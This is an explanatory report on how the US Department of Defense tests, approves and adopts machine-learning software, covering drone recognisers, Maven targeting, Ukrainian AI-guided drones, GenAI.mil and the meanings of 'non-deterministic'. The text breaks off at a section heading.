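# Machine learning and non-deterministic software in the US Department of Defense: adoption and assurance in contested environments

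## Defence software and how it is tested and accepted

The United States Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, runs the country's armed forces and buys their equipment. Nearly all of that equipment depends on software, from aircraft flight controls to systems that sort intelligence reports. Engineers used to write all of this software as explicit instructions. Some of it now uses machine learning, in which developers give a program examples from which it learns how to turn inputs into outputs. Before a unit may use either kind, the Department puts the software through a long sequence of tests and approvals to gather evidence that it works. That sequence developed around aircraft and missiles, whose designs change slowly.

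Military software also gets too little realistic feedback. Commercial software on the internet faces hostile users every day, so its makers soon learn where it breaks. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, report in *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) that a defence system may run for years before it sees combat, and that quite shallow bugs can survive until then.

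### A drone that may lose its radio link

A ground unit might send out a small drone to look for enemy vehicles. The drone's camera films the terrain below. A vehicle recogniser gives each image a label, such as "tank", "lorry" or "civilian car", and a score for how well the label fits. A flight controller keeps the drone stable and steers it from point to point. A radio link carries the video and labels to an operator, who checks them and sends orders back.

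While the link works, the operator can catch the recogniser's mistakes. An opponent can cut the operator off with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns the signal in noise. The drone must then rely on what it has on board. Depending on its orders, it may log the positions of vehicles for later, follow one of them, or attack. This is an example of a contested environment, in which an opponent deliberately interferes with a system's signals, surroundings, data or software.

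The jammed drone combines autonomy and artificial intelligence, which people often confuse. Autonomy means that a machine carries out a task without outside control, and artificial intelligence is one way to achieve it. A drone that follows a fixed rule to fly home when its link fails is autonomous but uses no machine learning. The same vehicle recogniser, running on an analyst's desktop to sort photographs for a person to review, uses machine learning without being autonomous.

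### Written rules and learned components

The flight controller contains rules that a person wrote. For example, a rule might make the aircraft return to its launch point if the battery falls below 20 per cent. A reviewer can read that rule and ask whether 20 per cent is enough against a headwind. A tester can set the battery to 21 per cent and then to 19 and watch what happens. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), even very elaborate programs of this sort, including some once considered artificial intelligence, are "just software" and pose only the usual difficulties of testing software.

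A comparable rule for "this is a tank" is very hard to write, because tanks differ in shape, crews hide them under nets and trees, and the same tank looks different at dusk. So the developers build a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The recogniser takes in an image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies and adds these in successive layers, using adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during training, and produces a score for each possible label.

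In a simplified example, the recogniser receives only two numbers about an object, its squareness (0.8) and its warmth (0.2). It multiplies each by a parameter and adds the results. Both parameters start at 0.5, so the score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A person has labelled the object a tank, so the score should have been 1. The training program raises each parameter in proportion to the error and to its input. With a step size of 0.5, the parameters become 0.70 and 0.55, and the score for the same object rises to 0.67. After many such corrections on different pictures, the parameters settle at values that give about the right score for most of the examples.

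Developers then usually freeze the parameters and install the recogniser on the drone. Running it on new images is called inference. The calculation produces a score for every image, without indicating whether the image resembles the training pictures.

Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual parameters usually do not represent anything a person could name, such as a gun barrel or a track. A reviewer therefore cannot read the recogniser the way they can read the battery rule. An engineer can fix a fault in the battery rule by editing the line, but if the recogniser misses tanks under snow, a developer has to collect snowy pictures and retrain it, which may also change how it behaves on pictures without snow. Some learned components are also non-deterministic, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input.

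The recogniser was trained by supervised learning, with people supplying the right answer for every training image. Unsupervised learning searches for groupings in unlabelled data, which is useful for spotting anomalies. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that involve a series of choices, such as navigation or electronic warfare, where success shows only at the end and training rewards whole strategies.

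A large language model is a learned component with billions of parameters, trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It responds to a written request by producing a reply piece by piece. People use it for many tasks that its developers did not specifically train it to do, from summarising reports to writing code.

### What the buyer would want to be sure of

Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a system will do what is required and nothing harmful. The word "justified" matters. An operator who has flown the drone on ten quiet days may feel very confident and have little ground for it. Put plainly, the drone's buyer would want to be sure of the following:

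- In the places, seasons and weather where the unit will fly, the recogniser finds most of the enemy vehicles.
- It very rarely labels an ambulance, a farm vehicle or a friendly tank as an enemy one.
- When jamming starts, the drone does what its operator expects it to do, whether that is to carry on, come home or land.
- An opponent cannot cheaply fool it with paint, decoys or false signals, or get into its software.
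- Someone can stop it while the link holds, and it keeps within set limits when the link fails.
- All of this remains true after the next software update.

If the drone can release a weapon by itself, some of these wishes become requirements. Under the Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, as the Department of Defense guidebook summarises it, a review panel must verify before formal development begins that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The panel must also verify that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, get further orders, or break off. It must check that the design and the plan for its use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that there are plans for testing under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary.

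In verification, engineers check whether the developers built the system to its specification, a statement of required behaviour exact enough to judge an output right or wrong. In validation, they check whether the system serves the mission. Suppose the drone's specification requires the recogniser to label correctly 90 per cent of the vehicles in a set of daytime desert photographs. It scores 93 per cent, so it passes verification. The unit then deploys to wooded hills and flies mostly at dusk. The recogniser now misses half the vehicles, so it fails validation, although no one broke the contract. The specification was at fault because it described the wrong operating conditions (the range of places, weather, targets, signals and uses for which the system is meant to work).

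A buyer has to combine several kinds of evidence before drawing a conclusion. One way to set out that evidence is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For the drone, the claim might be that it will not attack a civilian vehicle while jammed, within stated operating conditions. The supporting evidence would be the recogniser's error rates on images not used in training, the results of flights under jamming, and a proof that the flight controller blocks any weapon release outside a marked area. A sceptic can then check whether each item supports the claim. The National Academies committee of 2025 favoured assurance cases that programs update whenever the software changes. It also recommended that DARPA, the Department's research agency, sponsor work on how to create and maintain them, which suggests that the practice was still some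 way from routine.

### From requirement to fielding

The drone begins as a requirement, a statement by the armed forces of something they need to be able to do. For years, the joint process for approving requirements was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which was widely criticised as slow. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* includes eliminating that system, and a Joint Force Requirements Process has replaced it (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2026).

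A program office then takes charge, led by a program manager who balances cost, schedule and performance. The Secretary announced a reorganisation in November 2025. Under it, the program manager answers directly to a portfolio acquisition executive, who is responsible for a group of related systems (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The program office also prepares the test and evaluation master plan, which sets in advance the thresholds the system must meet and the points at which someone decides whether to continue.

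The contractor designs the drone, gathers and labels the training images, trains the recogniser and runs its own checks. Since March 2025 the Department has preferred a "software pathway" for developing software, including the software inside weapons. Programs on this pathway deliver in short cycles, with the first usable delivery due within a year, and users see early versions.

Programs that use artificial intelligence may also deal with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office leads the Department's policy on data and AI and runs shared AI systems. The Department moved the office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*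 that the office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows an executive order on terminology and does not reflect a technical change.

#### Developmental and operational test

Testers use developmental test to find faults and check the design against requirements while the system is still being developed. For the drone, they would first run the recogniser on a bench with labelled images that the developers had held back from training. They would then mount it on the aircraft and see whether the camera, recogniser and flight controller work together, for instance when vibration blurs the picture. Later they would fly it on a range with a jammer switched on. The developmental test office (formally Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments) sits under the research and engineering chief, writes guidance such as the 2025 guidebook, and monitors programs to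 see which need its attention. *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, says this testing runs "from concept to combat" and is used in part to judge whether a system is ready for operational test.

In operational testing, typical users operate the drone under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A soldier with ordinary training launches it in bad weather against vehicles whose crews are trying to hide. Testers assess whether the unit can accomplish its mission with the drone and whether the drone survives. A recogniser with excellent scores can still fail at this stage, for example by raising so many false alarms that operators stop looking at them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this stage. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*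 (Scanlon, 2026) describes the office as the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work before they reach the field. The Department cut the office's staff heavily in 2025.

For aircraft, developmental and operational test were traditionally separate phases. A design that failed developmental test went back to the engineers, one that failed operational test went back to developmental test, and one that passed both was cleared for use. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, found that this arrangement had worked well for most of the service's weapons for some 70 years. It also concluded that the arrangement fails for software and AI, because it was not designed for them. The finding covers one service as of 2023, but the reasoning also applies to the drone, because a clean hand-over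 from one phase to the next assumes that the design has stopped changing.

#### Authorization to operate

Even after passing its tests, the drone needs an authorization to operate before it can connect to a military network. A senior official, called the authorizing official, grants this by accepting the cybersecurity risk of running the system. The process draws on a federal catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls, several hundred of which typically apply to a military system. It covers people and procedures as well as code, so the same software currently needs a separate authorization when used for a different mission.

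*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) follows a hypothetical program manager trying to field a commercial drone swarm with AI software. No accessible directory lists what each authorizing official has authority over. The manager could try the Air Force official for aircraft, the Army official for security forces, or others, and any of them may have a backlog of more than a year. Their incentives also conflict with the manager's, because authorizing officials answer for data breaches but face no penalty for delay, while program managers earn credit for delivering on time. The two roles are deliberately separate so that schedule pressure does not override security.

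It is hard to establish how long authorization takes in practice. Carroll looked for baseline figures, in public and inside government, and found none. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, which shows that long delays occur but not how common they are. The authorization concerns whether an intruder could get into the drone's software, so a drone could receive one even if its recogniser cannot tell a tank from a tractor.

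#### Updates after fielding

The drone's recogniser will sooner or later encounter something that was not in its training images. For example, the enemy might weld metal cages onto its tanks, and the recogniser might then label the tanks as lorries. The 2023 National Academies committee treated such surprises as certain and described the cycle that has to follow. The aircraft must record what its camera sees, someone must get the recordings back to the developers, and people must label them. The developers then retrain the recogniser, and testers try the new version in both old and new conditions before units receive it. Commercial tools for this cycle are often designed for a constant, fast data connection, which a unit near the front is unlikely to have.

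Retraining can change every parameter in the recogniser. The test reports behind the original approval then cover a version that is no longer in use, and the program office has to decide how much of the testing to repeat. Waiting for approval can also do harm. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes recalled that fixes for known faults went unused until they were authorized, and believed that civilians had died because of the software.

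## Why the Department is adopting machine learning

Engineers cannot read a learned component line by line, and each retraining can put earlier test results out of date. The Department is adopting such components anyway. Its case rests on six premises:

1. Sensors collect more data than analysts can read.
2. Commanders need decisions faster than their staffs can produce them.
3. When an opponent jams the radio link, the machine has to decide on board.
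4. Nobody can write adequate rules for some tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in an image.
5. Rivals are adopting machine learning too.
6. Commercial models are improving quickly, and the Department can buy them.

Data volume and speed are reasons to use machine learning mostly in headquarters, while jamming is a reason to use it mostly in drones and missiles. Evidence for one use therefore does little to support the other.

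Adoption is already broad. The Department had reported 378 AI "use cases" by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A use case is any specific situation in which the Department uses AI, so a targeting system for a whole command and a small office tool could each count as one. The total therefore gives little idea of scale.

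### More data than analysts can read

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch the footage. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing what they recorded. Precise figures for the backlog are not public, so *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, uses a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. At that rate, the company would need about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year to keep up.

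The Department started Project Maven in 2017 to deal with this problem. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes the original project as a narrow experiment to help analysts make sense of drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project has since produced the Maven Smart System, which puts video, satellite pictures, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. Computer-vision models search the pictures and mark each possible target with a yellow box. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

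In March 2026 the deputy secretary decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. By September all US combatant commands were using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

Much of the time Maven saves may have little to do with machine learning. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Common data formats and a shared map would explain a good part of the time saved, and ordinary deterministic software can provide both. Maven also helps users compare the aircraft available for a strike by distance, fuel and time to target, which a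 conventional program can do too.

A learned component is hard to replace for finding vehicles in images, but an analyst still has to check what it finds. If the software raises too many false alarms, analysts will have a backlog of detections to check instead of video to watch. Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School made the general point in *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that these systems help only if engineers design them to reduce the user's mental load.

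### Decisions faster than staffs can make them

After the software finds a possible target, people still have to confirm it, choose a weapon and approve the strike. A mobile missile launcher may have moved by then. *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, a briefing by the Department of Defense's technology office, predicts that the required speed of decisions will "accelerate dramatically".

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and sensors and networks also improved over those twenty years, but it still suggests a very large saving in labour.

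The biggest wartime use so far was the air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By then Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A former Maven technology chief said such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, suggest courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders could ask for a list of, say, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

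Central Command used these tools to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to press reports cited by Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The total reached 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry call the tempo more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from that of having more aircraft, missiles or prepared target files. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no public data are available to check this.

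The Department wants to go even faster. In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* on a tool built from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps.

#### Heavy use and military effect

Officials often cite how much people use these systems. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that Maven's daily use during the Iran campaign reached about 20 billion tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425 per cent. Based on the article's figure for a heavy user of a commercial chatbot, 80,000 such people would use that many tokens in a day. When asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war. Token counts also rise when officers have to repeat a request because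 the earlier answers were poor.

The number of targets struck has a similar weakness, because it measures what the attacker did. US officials say the speed of the strikes kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. Testing that claim would require knowing what Iran could still do afterwards and how a slower campaign would have gone.

Speed also leaves less time for checking. On the first day of the campaign, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment described by Klare, US maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. In the same account, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare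 considers it unclear whether AI played a role. Critics fear that automation bias, the tendency of people to approve whatever a machine recommends, will make such errors more common.

A simple program might help with this kind of mistake by holding back any target whose map entry nobody had reviewed in the past six months. It would need no training data, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. It would also slow the campaign, since someone would have to review the old entries.

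### Deciding on board when the link fails

A drone cannot use software at headquarters once a jammer has cut its radio link. According to the Department of Defense briefing, troops will have to work with intermittent communications, so systems must run their models on board. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, because both sides there jam heavily and each builds several million drones a year.

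Most of the attack drones are small and cheap, and a pilot wearing goggles steers them by live video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot may lose control just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target from farther away and flips a switch. An on-board computer then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the pilot's link. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would cross a 250-metre jamming zone in ten seconds.

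For *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) spoke to a pilot who had attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said his unit could not have hit it without AI guidance. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a similar attack, in which the drone stayed locked on the vehicle despite a patchy video link.

#### Hit rates with and without guidance

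The clearest comparison is in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Other figures for hand-flown drones are higher. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that their hit rate had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team, published his own statistics in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025).

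| Drones | Reported success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, typical | 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Flown by hand, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Flown by hand, no skill level given | 30–50% | Unnamed official, via GZERO Media |
| Flown by hand, one team in 2024–25 | 43% of sorties flown; 20–30% if declined missions count | Records kept by Jajcay |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |

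The data are not very good. CSIS took its figures from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than from counted sorties. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, but some of the companies sell guidance systems. The sources also define success differently. Jajcay counted a sortie as successful only if the drone hit the intended target and its charge went off, whereas the guided drones in the CSIS study had to strike within a "reasonable radius".

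Reported success rates may also leave out drones that never reach a target, because a pilot can switch on the guidance only after finding one. If 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 of those hit, the manufacturer could truthfully report a success rate of 75 per cent, even though only 30 per cent of the drones the unit launched hit their targets.

Jajcay's records allow a rough check. His team hit its target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to enemy jamming. If guidance had saved every jammed drone, the overall hit rate would have been about 62 per cent if those drones had hit as often as the rest, and 74 per cent if they had all hit. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore conceivable for a team like his, but optimistic unless guidance also corrects the pilots' own mistakes, which its makers say it does. Even at 80 per cent, his team's hit rate would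 not have doubled. The three- to fourfold gain that CSIS reports depends on a very low starting rate.

Ukrainian units evidently find the guidance useful. Ukraine started with 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of a total of nearly 2 million drones bought. An analyst estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the technology was widespread by July 2026, first on short-range drones and then on ones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Axe thinks AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

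#### What the Ukrainian results leave open

These results mostly concern drones flying to a target that a person has already chosen. Following a chosen vehicle through a video is much easier than deciding that a shape under a net is a tank. Ukraine also says that a human must make any decision to strike. These results are therefore not enough to support the Department's case if the jammed drone has to pick out vehicles by itself. Some Ukrainian systems are moving in that direction. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's description of drones that identify military equipment during the final approach. But CSIS found that the systems it studied typically did not find, select and attack targets independently.

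There are simpler ways to deal with jamming. One Ukrainian guidance system has a cruise-control mode, which needs only a fixed rule to keep the drone at the same height, speed and heading until it is out of the jamming. A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but the cable can snag, and ten kilometres of it roughly doubles the drone's price. Jajcay would often have preferred a mortar to a drone. A mortar shell costs less than $100, compared with about $500 for a drone sortie, and he could not remember his team striking anything beyond a mortar's range.

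The Department is nevertheless investing heavily in drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the Department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of its second competition. That total does not show how many of them can work without a link, or how well. The Air Force is developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters. The Department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memo set those deadlines two months after the Secretary proposed the command.

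### Tasks for which nobody can write the rules

Too much data, too little time and broken radio links are all reasons to let software do more, but they do not show that the software has to use machine learning.

For the drone, a programmer might write a rule that detects a tank's gun and turret as a long thin shape sticking out of a broad flat one. The rule would also match a lorry carrying a telegraph pole, and it would miss a tank whose gun pointed straight at the camera. The programmer could add exceptions for both, but a tank crew with a net and some branches could then create a case the rules didn't cover in a few minutes.

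Training on examples has given better results. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, used openly available data to train a recogniser that distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks. The computer and camera fit in a module about the size of a bar of soap, and the system locks on from a kilometre away. Across the Ukrainian industry, recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average, according to CSIS. These figures again come from interviews, and a longer range does not mean that the system identifies objects correctly more often.

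Even if machine learning is the only workable way to recognise vehicles, it may still do so badly. Johnson compared military tactics with five civilian uses of AI, including loan approval and self-driving cars, on ten factors that make decisions difficult, and rated military tactics as extreme on all ten. The situation changes quickly, and the margin for error is very small. Training data are costly and hard to obtain. Some are classified, some would have to come from exercises, and an enemy might corrupt them.

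Many of the drone's other tasks do have exact rules. It can hold its height, return home and stay inside a marked area without machine learning. It can even find some targets without using images. An air-defence radar has to transmit, so a conventional program can identify it by comparing its signal with a table of known ones.

The same distinction applies to office work. Stanley told a conference audience that included a Defense One reporter that 90 per cent of the language in many defence contracts was standard, and that AI could often make the straightforward updates. A template with blanks would cover much of that work and produce the same wording every time.

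### Rivals are adopting it too

In a January 2026 memorandum setting out the Department's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told the Department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended (Department of War, 2026). In September the Department's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

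Rivals are pursuing AI. Russian developers announced in May 2025 that serial production of the Tyuvik attack drone had begun, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The developers say that an operator picks the target and the drone strikes it autonomously. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, traces the Department's AI policy to China's national plan of 2017 and notes that a US commission warned in 2021 that America was not ready to compete.

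The American drone maker Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan where jamming was rare. The drone's radio used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine to develop a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. One thing the X2 had lacked was a radio that could change frequency, which is ordinary engineering. The example supports adapting quickly, but it does not show that every adaptation needs machine learning.

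A rival's purchases are also poor evidence that a technology works, because the rival may be making a mistake. The best response to a new weapon doesn't have to resemble it either. Against Russian drones, more jammers may help more than more drones. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the outcome of the competition depends more on how widely a military can integrate a capability than on who fields the most advanced version first. Rivalry makes it more urgent to adopt whatever works, but someone still has to show that a particular recogniser works.

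### Commercial models that improve quickly

The Department used to build many of its own AI tools. Private companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and the Department's strategy is to benefit from this spending by fielding the companies' newest models within weeks of release. Buying these models also lets the Department share development costs with millions of civilian customers.

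The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website where military personnel, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models. The Department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and staff had used it to create 100,000 agents by April. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was added on 31 August 2026, and xAI's Grok at about the same time. The services have made GenAI.mil their preferred general-purpose AI system.

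James Mazol, a senior official, said in September that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. He said 80,000 were using generative AI when the present administration began. Harper (2026) reported these figures in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, one day before Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. The site can't have more users in a week than it has ever had in total, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or count something different.

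There is less evidence about what people accomplish with GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said that a team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both men were promoting the programme. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, pointed out that the quality of the work remained unproven. The Department could test these claims by giving readers reports written with and without the tool, without telling them which were which, and by counting the hours spent on corrections.

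The Department can wait months to use a model after it becomes available to buy. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported a planned release date, but the release came almost two months late. Courtney found that authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer across the services. Stanley said that going from a call for proposals to authorization could take 18 months. Computing power is also short, and he told Harper's conference audience that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity".

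Suppliers also bring their own terms. For some time, Anthropic was the only company with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, on the Department's classified networks. In 2026 the Department demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required defence vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Michael admitted that the Department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a replacement to classified systems took a lot of work. On 1 May the Department increased the number of companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

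Progress in commercial language models helps the jammed drone only indirectly. The largest models need far more computing power than a small aircraft can carry, and skill at drafting reports does not help a recogniser identify a tank under a net. Ukrainian companies instead train small models on small sets of battlefield pictures and run them on cheap chips. They do benefit from civilian progress by starting from freely available computer-vision software, which saves them time and money.

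### The seven pace-setting projects

The January strategy turned the case for adoption into seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a sponsoring organisation:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with, and against, AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
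- Ender's Foundry improves simulations, and feeds what happens in operations back into them.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons in "hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, which the strategy wants to change from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", without giving much detail.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the whole workforce, eventually at every level of classification.
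- Enterprise Agents works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

The leaders had to report progress every month, and users had to demonstrate a first version of each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Department had missed that deadline and had not publicly reported the projects' status. GenAI.mil has the fullest public record, but the Department opened it a month before the strategy named it as a project.

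The strategy also calls for the Department to judge these efforts by how quickly systems reach users, how much people use them, and how they affect the mission. Usage and mission effect are to be the main basis for future funding. Usage is the easiest of the three to measure, but a program office can raise it by handing out accounts or switching off an older tool. Measuring the effect on a mission requires a comparison with units that did the same job without the software.

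## What non-deterministic means, and what counts as correct

Writers on military AI often call learned systems non-deterministic and ordinary software deterministic. Johnson contrasted traditional systems, whose output engineers can predict from the input and conditions, with AI systems that are "complex and nondeterministic". Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Department's AI office, drew a similar contrast in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* and warned that testing processes built around deterministic systems can be insufficient for AI.

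This division does not fit the jammed drone. Its vehicle recogniser has frozen parameters, so it normally gives the same scores whenever it receives the same image. But a ten-line program with no machine learning can give a different answer on every run if one line picks a random number. People use "non-deterministic" in at least four senses, and in some of them the same input does not really produce different outputs.

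### Four uses of the word

#### Random sampling

A large language model calculates a score for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities and then picks a token, often at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent with four possible next actions, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of each action is

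p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(4)/T)]

where z(i) is the action's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the customer's order 63.7 per cent of the time, passes the case to a person 20.2 per cent of the time, asks a question 14.2 per cent of the time and refuses the request 1.9 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of look-ups to 86.9 per cent. An agent that refuses a customer about once in 50 runs is therefore working as designed.

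Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. They can also record the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, and use it to replay the same draws.

#### Arithmetic and timing

Even at temperature zero, a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 three times gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the three 4s first gives 12, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,012, which rounds to 1,010.

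*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model was sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

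Thinking Machines traced the variation to the way the server groups requests, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. The server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same set of requests would always produce the same answers, so the server is deterministic if everyone's requests count as its input, but non-deterministic from the point of view of any one user, who can't control what other people send. When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

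The drone's recogniser does not share its computer with other users, so this problem should hardly affect it in flight. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that text classifiers gave identical scores on repeated runs when their set-up stayed the same. Differences appeared when the experimenters changed a setting, such as the numerical precision.

Moving a recogniser from a test bench to an aircraft can change several such settings at once. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025), an object detector drew different boxes on different processors because the software broke ties between equally scored boxes in a different order. Sorting the boxes by a fixed rule restored agreement. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran one model on five phones, using the same photographs. Two gave different results from the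 other three, probably because they decompressed the image files differently. Testers therefore need results from the drone's own computer, with its own camera software.

Timing can also affect the result. If the drone's computer is busy and skips a camera frame, the recogniser receives a different picture than it would on an otherwise identical run.

#### Retrained or replaced models

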